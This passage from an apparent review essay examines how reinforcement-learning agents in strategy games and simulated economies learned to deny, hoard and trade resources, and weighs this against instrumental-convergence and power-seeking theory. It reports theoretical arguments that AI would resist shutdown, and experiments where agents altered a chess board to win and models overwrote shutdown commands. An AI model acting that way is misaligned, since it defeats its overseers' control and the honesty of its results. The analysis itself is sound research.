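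The agents also built city tiles in long rows, which the researchers compare to the Great Wall. These walls use more fuel than compact blocks because each city tile burns 23 units per night turn, minus 5 for every friendly tile next to it. Four tiles burn 520 units over a night in a square block and 620 in a row, but the row is twice as wide and so makes a longer barrier. The share of city tiles that survived to the end of a game rose during training, but this measure combines the effects of walls, blocks and better access to fuel, so the evidence for the walls' defensive value comes from examples.

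In one illustrated game, the network faced agents that each made their own decisions. It gradually surrounded them with cities and controlled every resource on the map by turn 120. It won 98 of 100 games against these opponents, but that figure reflects all its advantages, not just the encirclement.

#### Saving trees and storing fuel

Wood in Lux grows back by 2.5% per turn, rounded up, on any tile that holds less than 500 and still has some left. A tile with 400 wood regrows 10 per turn, half of what one worker can gather from it, while an empty tile never recovers. The agents learned to leave trees standing and built cities near them to keep the enemy away. In some games they collected more than five times the wood that the map had held at the start. As in the Commons Game, agents that conserved a resource also kept others from it. The amount of wood collected measures only the conservation,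 though, and the agents may also have built cities beside forests because that shortens their supply lines.

The agents came closest to hoarding with fuel. In one game on a fixed map, Chen and colleagues found that the total fuel grew until turn 240, when three nights remained. After that, the agents focused on building city tiles. In other games, they cut down the protected trees near the end, and some cities finished with very little fuel. The agents had therefore learned to stop saving fuel when it no longer helped them win.

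Chen and colleagues consider this switch from saving to building impressive because it requires calculating how much fuel all the cities and workers will use. But the network's inputs included the current turn, each team's total fuel and fuel cost, and whether each city tile could survive the night, so it did not have to do all of that arithmetic. A fairly simple learned rule based on these inputs might produce the same switch.

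### Where the tactics came from

The table sorts the main tactics by origin. "Discovered" means the agent learned the tactic without a reward or human example specific to it, although it may have learned the necessary skills from earlier rewards.

| Tactic | System | Origin | Evidence that agents used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying creeps | OpenAI Five | Rewarded directly | Reward known, frequency not reported |
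| Gathering gold | OpenAI Five | Rewarded directly | Described by the researchers |
| Buying items and replacing consumables | OpenAI Five | Scripted by the designers | Part of the system |
| Concentrating resources in the strongest heroes | OpenAI Five | Discovered, with help from shared rewards and scripts | Described by the researchers |
| Build order | AlphaStar | Imitated from humans | Part of the training |
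| Destroying enemy drones early | CodeCraft | Rewarded directly | Described, with recorded games |
| Diagonal rows of workers | Lux | Discovered | Frequency measured, effect on the enemy illustrated |
| City tiles as walls | Lux | Building rewarded at first, placement discovered | Illustrated |
| Sparing trees | Lux | Discovered | Wood collected measured, guarding illustrated |
| Storing fuel, then switching to building | Lux | Fuel rewarded at first, timing discovered | Measured in one game |

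## Simulated economies since 2020, stockpiling, blocking and withholding

Ruining an opponent's income helps an agent win a strategy game, but in an economy with trade it can reduce the agent's own income, because a rival for a resource such as wood may also be the best customer for it. Since 2020, researchers have trained agents in several small simulated economies with trade and recorded what the agents kept, what they traded and whom they shut out.

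### Gathering and building

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) tests tax policies in a game about gathering and building. Four agents play for 1,000 steps on a map split into quarters by water, with some gaps in the water. They collect wood and stone, which reappear at random on certain squares. An agent can use one unit of each to build a house on the square where it stands, which immediately earns it coins. Agents can also post offers on a shared market to buy or sell wood and stone for coins.

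The agents differ in building skill, so a house earns one of them 11.3 coins and the others 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2. Moving, gathering, trading and building all cost labour, at the same rates for everyone. An agent's utility is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the number of coins it holds and L is all the labour it has done so far. The positive number η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in u.

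If η were 0.5, a value invented for this example, a house that pays 22.2 coins would add 2.1 to the first term for an agent with 100 coins, but only 1.1 for an agent with 400. The house takes the same labour in both cases, so an agent eventually becomes rich enough that building another isn't worth the effort.

This formula directly rewards holding coins, so accumulating them is not evidence that agents discover hoarding. It doesn't include wood or stone, so an agent that finishes the game with 50 units of wood gets no reward for them. An agent that buys wood loses reward immediately because it spends coins. Materials are useful only if the agent later sells them or builds with them. Gathering them is therefore instrumental, and stockpiling them would be learned hoarding.

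The agents mostly sold materials instead. In an example game without taxes, which Zheng and colleagues describe as typical, the two least skilled builders built nothing. One collected wood, the other stone, and both sold what they found. The most skilled agent bought materials and built almost full time. The remaining agent built several houses early, then switched to gathering and selling.

The payoffs for houses explain these roles, which nobody assigned. Building with one unit of wood and one of stone earns the least skilled agent at most 11.3 coins and the most skilled up to 22.2. Leaving labour aside, both gain if the less skilled agent sells the pair to the more skilled one at any price between those figures. Withholding wood from the skilled builder would lower the builder's score without raising anyone else's.

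### Houses as walls

An agent cannot walk through another agent's house, so a row of houses could close off a forest for the rest of the game. Zheng and colleagues note that one agent might block another's access to resources. They report that their trained agents learned a strategy without blocking, although human players did block one another.

The human players were paid volunteers from an online job site, who played in groups of four and earned a bonus that rose with their utility. Some kept others out of areas with resources or trapped them in corners. The researchers imply that players built houses for this purpose, though a player can also block a narrow gap by standing in it. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a later paper with the same title, kept the rule that allows houses to act as walls. The learned behaviours they highlight include specialisation and tax avoidance, but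 not blocking. The evidence that anyone used houses as walls therefore comes from the human players.

The game differed slightly for people and agents. The researchers turned off trading for the human players because they could not find a usable enough interface, and they made building the only action that required labour. They think the lack of trade partly explains the blocking, and that people may also share an intuition that fencing off resources works.

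The trade explanation is plausible. A skilled builder that walls off a forest also shuts out the gatherers who supply it with wood, which matters only if the builder can buy from them. But a wall of houses would cost little, since a house earns the same coins wherever it stands, and a gatherer that fenced off the only good forest might charge more for wood. The absence of blocking could mean that blocking was unprofitable, or that the agents never learned a profitable way to do it. Agents trained in the version without trade would make a better comparison with the human players.

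### Moving income between tax periods

Zheng and colleagues divided each game into ten tax periods of 100 steps. At the end of each period, the government taxed the agents' income and shared the revenue equally among them. High-income agents learned to alternate between periods of high income and periods when they held income back, which lowered their total tax.

Suppose the tax rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in total. If it earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other, it pays 70, which saves it 30. If the revenue is shared equally among four agents, its own share falls by 7.5, so it gains 22.5 coins overall. If the rates are reversed, it pays 40 in tax on steady earnings and 70 on uneven earnings.

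The agents shifted income under a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez and under the learned tax policy, both of which taxed some high incomes at lower rates than incomes below them. In the 2021 experiments, Zheng and colleagues did not observe this shifting under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates only rise with income.

An agent could shift income by gathering materials in one period and building with them in the next, which would be hoarding for a tax advantage. It could also do so by working less in some periods. Zheng and colleagues describe the agents as moving labour between periods, but their evidence is incomes and tax bills, which don't establish that the agents stockpiled wood or stone.

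### Bartering fruit

Agents can easily save coins for trade, because coins have no other use in the game. Fruit Market, the simulated economy in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022), has no money. Its goods are apples and bananas, which agents can eat for reward, so an agent that wants to trade a fruit must first resist eating it.

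Ten agents play for 1,000 steps on a map of fruit trees. Half are Apple Farmers, who harvest two apples from a ripe apple tree in one step but have only a 5% chance per step of getting two bananas from a banana tree. An apple is worth 1 point to them and a banana is worth 8. For the other half, the Banana Farmers, these numbers are reversed. An agent loses 0.25 points for each step on the map. An agent that has not eaten for 30 steps also loses 1 point per step until it eats.

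To trade, an agent posts an offer such as "3 apples for 2 bananas", with at most three of each fruit. When two agents within four squares of each other have compatible offers, the game swaps the fruit automatically, so neither can take the other's fruit without giving its own. The agents had to learn what the offers did, but the designers built in this safe way to exchange.

The 16 agents in the training population each had their own network, whereas the agents in the building game shared one. They quickly learned to trade. Apple Farmers came to produce mostly apples and eat mostly bananas, and Banana Farmers did the reverse.

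Prices reflected how scarce each fruit was. When apple and banana trees were equally common, agents moved through several prices and settled on three apples for three bananas. When apple trees were twice as common, they settled on three apples for two bananas. The rewards did not force these prices, since trading at any available price was better than eating one's own produce. Even at three apples for one banana, an Apple Farmer gives up 3 points to get 8. The trading rules helped because the game matched the most generous offers first, which rewarded agents for undercutting one another.

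### Why trade needed a stock

When Johanson and colleagues removed the hunger penalty, trade did not develop, even though trained agents had almost never incurred the penalty. They then ran a version without the penalty in which farmers could not harvest the other fruit at all.

| Version | Fruit carried early in training | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger penalty | A surplus of the farmer's own produce | Began quickly |
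| No hunger penalty | Less than one of each fruit | Almost none |
| No hunger penalty, one kind of harvest only | Almost none until about 30 million steps, then a surplus | Began at about 30 million steps |

Without the penalty, Apple Farmers spent much of their time waiting for bananas, and a rough calculation with invented distances shows why. If the next tree is always three squares away and eating a fruit takes one step, collecting and eating two apples earns 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 points in five steps, or 0.25 per step. Two bananas take an average of 20 steps to harvest, during which the agent can eat the previous pair, so they earn 16 − 0.75 = 15.25 points in about 23 steps, or 0.66 per step. A farmer that doesn't know how to trade therefore does better by harvesting bananas, even though it is bad at producing them, and has few apples to offer.

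The hunger penalty makes waiting riskier. About one wait in five lasts longer than 30 steps, and a spare apple then saves the agent a point for every step after the 30th. Once agents carried spare fruit, they could try offers at random and discover that some led to a better meal.

Johanson and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that agents ate everything as soon as they picked it. Results from the version with one kind of harvest suggest that both explanations are partly right. Farmers in that version had plenty of the right fruit and eventually learned to trade, but at first they ate it immediately, and they learned to trade later than the farmers with the hunger penalty.

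The reserve was a form of hoarding. The agents received no reward for carrying fruit, but they received a penalty for going hungry, which Johanson and colleagues describe as reward shaping. In this economy, a small hoard made exchange possible.

Some agents later carried fruit as merchants. On one map, apples were plentiful in one region and bananas in another, and some farmers started in a neutral region. These farmers bought none of the fruit they were good at producing when trees in the neutral region were at least half as common as normal, but most bought some to resell when trees there were only a tenth as common. One Apple Farmer grew about 13 apples per game, bought 63 and sold 69. A merchant holds far more apples than it will eat, but only until it reaches a place where they sell for more.

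### Guarding food and giving it away

Fruit Market's swaps were automatic, so agents could not steal. The Trading Game in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) has no trading system. Agents can only pick up food and put it down, so any nearby agent can take what another has dropped.

Four agents live on a grid with patches of fruit in the two left corners and patches of greens in the two right corners. Each patch has five units of food. Agents automatically eat 0.1 units per step of each food they carry. Eating one kind earns 0.1 points per step, and eating both earns 1 point. Agents also receive points for collecting newly grown food, but not for picking up food that another agent dropped. Days and nights last 24 steps each. At night, an agent can lose up to 10 points per step in the dark, so all four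 gather in the three-by-three area lit by a campfire. There is too little daylight to collect both foods safely.

Each agent had its own network and trained with PPO, as the hide-and-seek agents did. For about 45,000 rounds of training after the agents learned to return to the fire, they sat there at night and ate what they had gathered. Then they began to trade. In four of five training runs, they formed two pairs, and the group exchanged about nine units of fruit and nine of greens over three nights.

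The partners stood on neighbouring squares, and each put down half a unit of food. They then swapped squares and picked up what the other had left. Standing on the same square would have been quicker, but the distance gave each agent time to take its food back. Garbus and Pollack tested this by taking control of each agent in turn and trying to cheat its partner. They either grabbed the partner's food without offering any or took back their own offer after the partner had put food down. In all four runs, every partner took its food back in time.

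Agents defended their food more strongly than the immediate stakes would suggest. Half a unit of food lasts five steps, so losing it lowers an agent's score by about 0.5 points, and only later, when its supply runs out early. A completed exchange adds about 4.5 points. Garbus and Pollack suggest that agents learned to guard their food so reliably because guarding it gave the partner a reason to offer something in return.

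The agents were worse at guarding against outsiders. When the researchers sent an agent from one pair to interfere with the other, the intruders stole at least once from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the intruder, others refused to trade while it stood next to them, and some stopped trading after the first theft. A pair might guard against one outsider but ignore another. The researchers speculate that a pair learned to defend itself if it had discovered trade well before the other agents, because those agents then had a reason to practise stealing.

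In the remaining run, the agents divided the patches unevenly. Purple collected both foods and had little need to trade. Blue and Orange shared a patch of fruit, and Pink had a patch of greens to itself. In every test of the final agents, Pink put down some of its surplus greens and traded with Blue while Orange went to collect them. When a researcher controlled Pink and left nothing for Orange, Orange moved onto the square that Pink and Blue needed for their exchange and put itself in position to take Blue's fruit.

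Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, an idea from anthropology in which the owner of food lets others take some because it isn't worth defending. Here, refusing meant missing an exchange. Based on their figures, giving away half a unit loses about 0.5 points and an exchange gains 4.5, so the gift is worthwhile if it raises the chance of completing one exchange by more than 11 percentage points. The loss is even smaller if Pink would never have eaten the greens.

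"Theft" is a loose description, because Orange took only what Pink had put down for it. Pink was closer to appeasing a troublemaker. Orange's response when it received nothing is a clearer case of denial, because Orange kept the other two from using the square, although it also stood to gain some fruit. Tolerated theft also appeared in three of ten further runs with unequal amounts of fruit and greens.

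In the runs with unequal amounts, agents with more food than they could ever eat had no reason to hoard the extra, because keeping it earned no more than giving it away. They sometimes dropped it without getting anything for it. Others then began to offer the scarce food in return, and the exchange rate settled near one for one, even though one food was 50% more plentiful than the other. In Fruit Market, by contrast, the plentiful fruit traded for less.

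### Selling less to earn more

Agents can also withhold goods to raise the price. Withholding is a long-standing concern in electricity markets, where storing power is expensive and customers hardly reduce their use when the price rises for an hour. Suppose two power stations can each produce 100 units at a cost of 20 per unit. The price is 30 if they sell all 200 units, and 60 if they sell 160 or fewer.

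If a station and its rival both sell everything, the station earns 100 × (30 − 20) = 1,000. If the station sells only 60 units, it earns 60 × (60 − 20) = 2,400. A learning agent that tried both actions often enough would come to prefer selling less, as the agent in the gate example came to prefer shutting the gate.

Withholding is not denial to a rival. The other station still sells 100 units, at the higher price, and its earnings rise from 1,000 to 4,000. The buyers lose, paying 9,600 for 160 units instead of 6,000 for 200. Imagining the game without the rival, as with the locked ramp, gives the same answer, because a single owner of both stations would gain even more by withholding, earning 6,400 instead of 2,000. Denial would be something like buying up the fuel the other station needs, which would lower its earnings. One way to tell the two apart in a simulation is to check whether rival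 sellers earn more or less when the agent holds back.

Each station would prefer that the other withhold. If one already sells only 60 units, the other earns 4,000 by selling everything and 2,400 by cutting back too. The incentive also disappears when sellers are small. If five stations had 40 units each, one would have to shut down to raise the price. It would then earn nothing instead of 400, while the others each earned 1,600. Similarly, an agent in the Commons Game that removed a rival had to share the benefit with all the other agents.

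The example shows that withholding can be profitable, but not that trained agents learn to do it. Fruit Market was a poor place to look for this behaviour because each game had five sellers of each fruit and the matching rule favoured whoever offered the better deal. When Johanson and colleagues made apple trees more common, agents produced more apples and the price fell, so this result gives no sign of withholding. The building game had only four agents, and in the example game different gatherers supplied wood and stone, so a gatherer had a better chance of influencing the price. Detecting withholding would require finding gatherers who kept materials, or left them uncollected, when selling at the going price would have covered their labour, and then checking whether this raised the price.

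### What made agents store goods or trade them

Trade depended heavily on how well an agent could manage alone. When Garbus and Pollack reduced the maximum night penalty from 10 points per step to 3, agents stayed out after dark to collect both foods themselves. They traded less, scored less and lost more points to the darkness in total. With no penalty, some agents dropped surplus food, but hardly any gave something in return. The harsher penalty raised scores because it stopped agents from settling for collecting both foods alone and kept them together long enough to discover trade.

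Johanson and colleagues found a similar obstacle in Fruit Market. When they multiplied everyone's reward for apples by five, many Apple Farmers ate their own apples for 5 points each, although trading one for a banana would have earned 8. Agents also traded less when they lost 1 point per step instead of 0.25. In both economies, agents learned to provide for themselves more easily than they learned a joint behaviour that was worth more to both sides.

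Agents stored goods when they had a later use for them, such as avoiding hunger or reselling at a better price. Some agents with surplus food they didn't want dropped it by the campfire instead of keeping it. In the strategy game Lux, agents also saved fuel for the nights ahead and stopped when it no longer helped them win. These agents accumulated goods for their own sake only in the building game, where the designers had made coins valuable in themselves.

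The clearest cases of obstruction came from players with no trade to lose. The people who blocked one another in the building game had no market. Orange had fruit to offer but no trading partner, because Blue had the same fruit and was already trading with Pink, and Purple had gathered both foods for itself. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since one involved people rather than trained agents. One possible test is to train agents with a market, then remove it and continue training to see whether they begin to build walls.

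## The dispute over whether these tactics are power-seeking

The agents in these games took control of resources while pursuing very different rewards, from picking apples to staying out of sight. Before any of these experiments, writers on AI risk had argued that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and resist interference because both are useful for almost any goal. Whether behavior such as locking a ramp supports that argument depends on exactly what the argument claims.

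### The instrumental convergence argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include tendencies to protect themselves and to acquire resources. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off. It also has a reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. Its goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it harms.

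In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some things make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples include survival, better technology and resources. He also wrote that an agent would often have a reason to eliminate potential threats to itself, which could include denying rivals the means to interfere.

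Bostrom also qualified the thesis for agents competing with others of similar power. Such an agent may lose more than it gains by acquiring more resources, and he wrote that the strategic considerations among powerful agents were not yet well understood. Most of the agents described so far faced competitors of roughly equal ability, so they fall in the area where Bostrom was least sure of his predictions.

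In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith builds an argument about catastrophe around power-seeking. He cites hide-and-seek as a rudimentary case of AI systems discovering that resources are useful, since the agents learned to control boxes and ramps without being directly rewarded for it. Other introductions to AI alignment use the game in the same way.

Hide-and-seek is a good example because the two teams had opposite rewards and both learned to take control of the ramps and boxes. But two goals are not a wide range, and the teams used the ramps differently. The seekers moved ramps to climb them, and only the hiders moved ramps to keep them out of use.

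### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the informal idea of being useful for many goals into mathematics. They measure the power an agent has in a given state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and γ is the discount factor. The reward function R gives every state a number, and E_R is the average over randomly chosen reward functions. V*_R(s, γ) is the return the agent would get from s if it played perfectly for R. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and cannot control it. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², …, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

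Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with doors to three rooms and must stay in whichever room it enters. Each room pays a fixed reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. The agent picks the room with the highest reward, M. Its later rewards are then worth M·γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction at the front of the formula, (1 − γ)/γ, leaves M. The agent's POWER is therefore the average value of M.

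With n rooms, the probability that every reward is below x is xⁿ. The average of the highest reward is

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

This gives a POWER of 3/4 for three rooms, 2/3 for two and 1/2 for one. A rival that locks two of the three doors therefore lowers the agent's POWER from 3/4 to 1/2, by 1/12 with the first door and 1/6 with the second. If there were ten doors, locking one would reduce it by less than 0.01. Denial does little damage while the victim has good alternatives, and more as they run out. Similarly, a hider that locked only one of the two ramps left the seekers another way into the fort.

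The drop from 3/4 to 1/2 is an average over goals. A third of the time, the agent's favourite room is the one still open, so the agent loses nothing. In the other cases it loses 3/8 on average. The calculation leaves out what the rival gains by locking the doors, which may be nothing.

### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

Suppose a door on the left leads to one room and a door on the right leads to two. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three rooms, and in four of them the best room is on the right. Going right is therefore the best choice in two-thirds of the arrangements, and the same is true for any three different rewards.

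Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, then swapping the rewards of matching states turns every reward function that favours the smaller side into one that favours the larger. Among all the rearrangements of a reward function, therefore, at least as many favour the larger side as the smaller.

They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent can still reach many others. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, but a surviving player can still reach thousands of outcomes. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of those rewards look nothing like the real score.

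However, more power is not always worth getting. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a place with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a place with a POWER of 2/3. From the first place, the agent can still reach everything it could reach from the second, but only by a detour. The action that leads to less power is therefore better for two-thirds of random rewards. A hider's trip to the ramps can also be a wasteful detour if it delays building the fort and the seekers cannot climb.

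### What the theorems assume

The theorems concern optimal policies in fully observable environments with finitely many states. The hide-and-seek agents saw only part of the arena, and their policies were not optimal, since the hiders took millions of games to learn to counter box surfing. The best policy also kept changing as their opponents learned.

Baker and colleagues trained the agents on one fixed reward, whereas Turner and colleagues' theorems are about how many rearrangements of a reward favour an action. That count is useful when the agent's reward is unknown. The hiders' reward is known, so one can check directly whether locking a ramp raises their score. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, so the rewards people use are not a random sample.

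The theorems apply more directly to hoarding and survival than to denial, because POWER measures an agent's own options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

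Alexander Turner has since become more critical of this approach. In a note on a post by Jacob Stavrianos, a researcher he mentored, he calls it a misconception that a reward function specifies an agent's goals. He thinks reward helps shape the network during training, but the trained network need not aim at it. In an online exchange, he also conceded that a critic was right that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan to achieve internal goals. If that is the right use for them, they have little bearing on a hider that locks ramps by a learned heuristic.

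### Extending the results to trained agents

One way to adapt POWER to imperfect agents is to replace perfect play with the best policy the agent has. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two places. The first leads easily to two final states. The second leads to three, but two of them are almost impossible to find because each requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number. The second place therefore gives a perfect player more power, but any realistic learner has more in the first.

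A loose ramp would always have helped a perfect seeker, but it gave the real seekers no usable power until they learned to climb it. The hiders began to lock ramps only after that, so their behaviour followed the seekers' actual abilities rather than those of a perfect player.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that agents be even approximately optimal. They consider procedures ranging from random choice to learning from experience, and ask whether each is retargetable, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect it towards different outcomes. If one option leads to most of the outcomes, then most settings direct the procedure towards that option, even when the procedure makes mistakes. They apply this reasoning to learned policies in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

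Baker and colleagues' training was retargetable to some extent. When the reward involved food, the hiders learned new tactics in some versions of the game but ignored the food in another. Turner and Tadepalli's result is still about most settings, so it can support a guess about an agent whose reward is unknown, but it doesn't explain why one particular agent locked a ramp.

### Power among several players

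Stavrianos extends POWER to games with several players. Given every player's current strategy, a player's power is the highest reward it could expect by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs, averaged over the goals it might have. In a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their powers add up to at least that total. They add up to exactly that total only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing its strategy alone.

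Chess between two beginners shows why the players' powers can add up to more than the one win available. Each plays so badly that the other could win by playing well, so both have the power to win, though only one will. As they improve, each loses the power to exploit the other's mistakes.

The invented hide-and-seek scores from earlier illustrate this for ramps. The hiders earn −24 if the seekers climb in after 60 scoring steps, 56 if the seekers ride a box in after 100, and 144 if the seekers never get in. The seekers earn the negative of each score. The following values treat each team as one player with a known goal.

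| State of play | Hiders' power | Seekers' power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramps loose, seekers climb them | 144 | 24 | 168 |
| Ramps locked, seekers have not yet learned to ride boxes | 144 | −56 | 88 |
| Ramps and spare boxes locked | 144 | −144 | 0 |

In the first row, the hiders could still earn 144 by locking the ramps, while the seekers already earn the most they can. Locking the ramps leaves the seekers only the boxes, and locking the boxes too leaves them nothing. The total then falls to zero, as the theorem requires when neither side can improve.

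The hiders' own power stays at 144 throughout, because they could have locked everything from the start. On this measure, locking reduces the seekers' power without adding to the hiders'. This is partly because Stavrianos considers games in which everyone chooses once and at the same time, so his measure cannot track how power shifts during a game. Once the seekers are free to move, hiders that have locked the ramps are in a much stronger position than hiders that have not.

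Stavrianos concludes that in games with several players, when one player gains power, another tends to lose it. He has proved this scarcity of power only for constant-sum games, and suspects that it disappears when all the players have the same reward. A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, proposes that power becomes scarcer as the players' goals become less aligned. The simulated economies fall between constant-sum games and games with a shared reward. An Apple Farmer who wants to buy bananas benefits from the Banana Farmers' ability to harvest them, so taking that ability away would hurt both.

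### The objection that the rules made denial the winning move

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still say that they show only competent play. Hide-and-seek is nearly zero-sum, the seekers needed ramps, and the designers gave the hiders a lock the seekers could not undo and time to use it, so any good enough learner would lock the ramps. A chess program that captures its opponent's queen also denies a resource, but nobody concludes that it would seize other computers to play more chess. Locking a ramp is likewise a move within the game, so it is not an example of what worried Omohundro, a robot that acts outside its game.

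A sceptic can also argue that a general drive to control resources should have shown up more widely. Agents in Gathering rarely shot one another when apples were plentiful, and agents in the building game did not wall off forests when they could trade. Hiders that had learned to lock ramps were no better at moving boxes in new tasks.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a review of research on AI scheming, reports that experimenters often measure power-seeking as a tendency to escape human control or to defeat people by illegitimate means, which fits this objection. By that measure, locking a ramp would not count, because the designers included locking for agents to use. Pushing ramps out through the walls comes closer, since it exploited a flaw in the simulation, but the hiders were still only trying to beat the seekers.

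### The reply that convergence requires no drive

The objection that denial was simply the winning move is convincing against the idea that the hiders had a drive for control, but the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't require one. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that filing a tax return helps people with many different goals, since it keeps them out of trouble, but nobody would say people have a drive to file tax returns. The thesis requires only that the same means be useful for many goals and that capable agents find them. Anyone who makes the objection already accepts that denial was useful.

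This reply makes the episodes weaker evidence for the thesis, because if the thesis means only that agents learn to do what earns reward, a game in which denial obviously earns reward adds little support. The harder question is how often denial helps in other settings and with other goals. Designers who build a contest over scarce objects determine the answer only for their own game. The episodes do count against the view, which Turner and colleagues mention, that worries about power-seeking merely project human traits onto machines. The hiders learned to control resources through ordinary training, with no built-in instinct to do so.

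In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that agents would actually pursue those things. Writers on the subject often conflate these claims, but the second does not follow from the first, because an agent may have other goals that outweigh the benefit. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

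The hiders had almost no reason not to lock a ramp. They lost no points for frustrating the seekers, and locking a ramp took only time. Hide-and-seek therefore shows how a useful tactic becomes actual behaviour in the easiest case, an agent with a single goal. It is weak evidence about an agent with many goals, some of which count against taking control.

Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The games offer little support for this claim because the agents' aims were limited to a short game on a small map. Some agents, such as the Lux agents that saved fuel, also stopped accumulating resources when it no longer helped.

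In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but that this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do, because its options can't always be ranked by power without knowing its goals. One possible example is a choice between a forest and a quarry, since wood and stone have different uses. The thesis predicts behaviour more reliably when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A small arena with perfect locks offers something like that chance, because a few actions can remove every way into the fort. Hide-and-seek is therefore an unusually favourable setting for the thesis, and its results may not carry over to places where control is harder to get.

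Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires, but Tarsney notes that he does not think power-seeking is convergent. They disagree about which choices serve most goals, and neither assumes that agents have an urge for power.

### Observations that would separate the readings

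The table sets out what each reading would lead one to expect if researchers changed the goals, removed the rivals or made denial useless.

| Change to the game | Denial is only the solution to certain contests | Denial is a useful means to many goals | Agents have a general drive for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many random rewards, with rivals present | Denial is rare | Denial is common | Denial is common, even where it gains nothing |
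| No rivals | Denial stops | Denial stops | Denial continues |
| Rivals present, but denial no longer pays | Denial stops | Denial stops | Denial continues |

Only the experiment with random rewards can distinguish between the first two readings. Researchers could keep the hide-and-seek arena, give each side a randomly chosen goal, such as standing in a certain place or arranging boxes in a pattern, and train new agents for each pair of goals. They would then count how often one side learned to keep objects from the other.

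The result would depend heavily on how often the goals conflicted. Suppose two agents each want one room, chosen at random from n, and a room holds only one agent. They want the same room with probability 1/n, so denial could help in a third of the pairs if there are three rooms, and in a thirtieth if there are thirty. If every goal required the same scarce ramp, nearly all the pairs would conflict. Omohundro's examples, such as energy and matter, are resources that almost every goal requires. A fair test would have to vary how much the goals depend on shared resources and report the results for each level.

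The published games are only a rough test of whether denying resources to others is useful for many different goals. Agents learned forms of denial while trying to collect apples, stay hidden or win, which suggests that denial helps with more than one goal. But researchers chose many of these games because they involved conflicts over resources, so the games cannot show how common denial would be across goals chosen at random.

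The other two changes would test for a drive, although an agent might also continue the behaviour out of habit. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. The agent hoarded keys beyond any use, but keys were a single kind of object that had been valuable in training. To be evidence of a general drive, the behaviour would have to extend to objects that had never been useful to the agent.

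*Lessons from a Chimp* describes a recent experiment in which AI agents playing chess against Stockfish, a powerful chess program, occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when told that they could not win by normal play. In another recent experiment, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and asked them to shut down partway through, and the models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command. These actions are harder to dismiss as moves within a game. But the models had a particular task in each experiment, so neither experiment measures how often they would behave the same way across many different goals.

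## Tests of whether learned resource control is a habit or a plan

Making ramps useless to the seekers should show whether a hider locks them from habit or as part of a plan. A hider acting from habit should keep locking them until new experience changes the habit, while one that plans should stop as soon as it predicts that locking them no longer helps.

In the two-move gate game from earlier, the trained agent's table entry is 0.9 for shutting the gate and 0 for waiting. Suppose the rival still stands nearby but can no longer reach the apple, and shutting the gate now loses the agent 0.2 points. Shutting is then worth 0.7 and waiting 0.9. A planner given this information waits in the first game. The Q-learning agent still has the old numbers in its table, so it keeps shutting the gate and waits only by chance, in about one game out of 20. It has to wait five times, which takes about 100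 games, before the entry for waiting (0.73) overtakes the entry for shutting.

Continuing to shut the gate when it no longer helps is evidence of habit only because shutting it carries a penalty of 0.2. Without the penalty, both actions would be worth 0.9, and a planner might keep shutting the gate too.

### Collecting keys that open nothing

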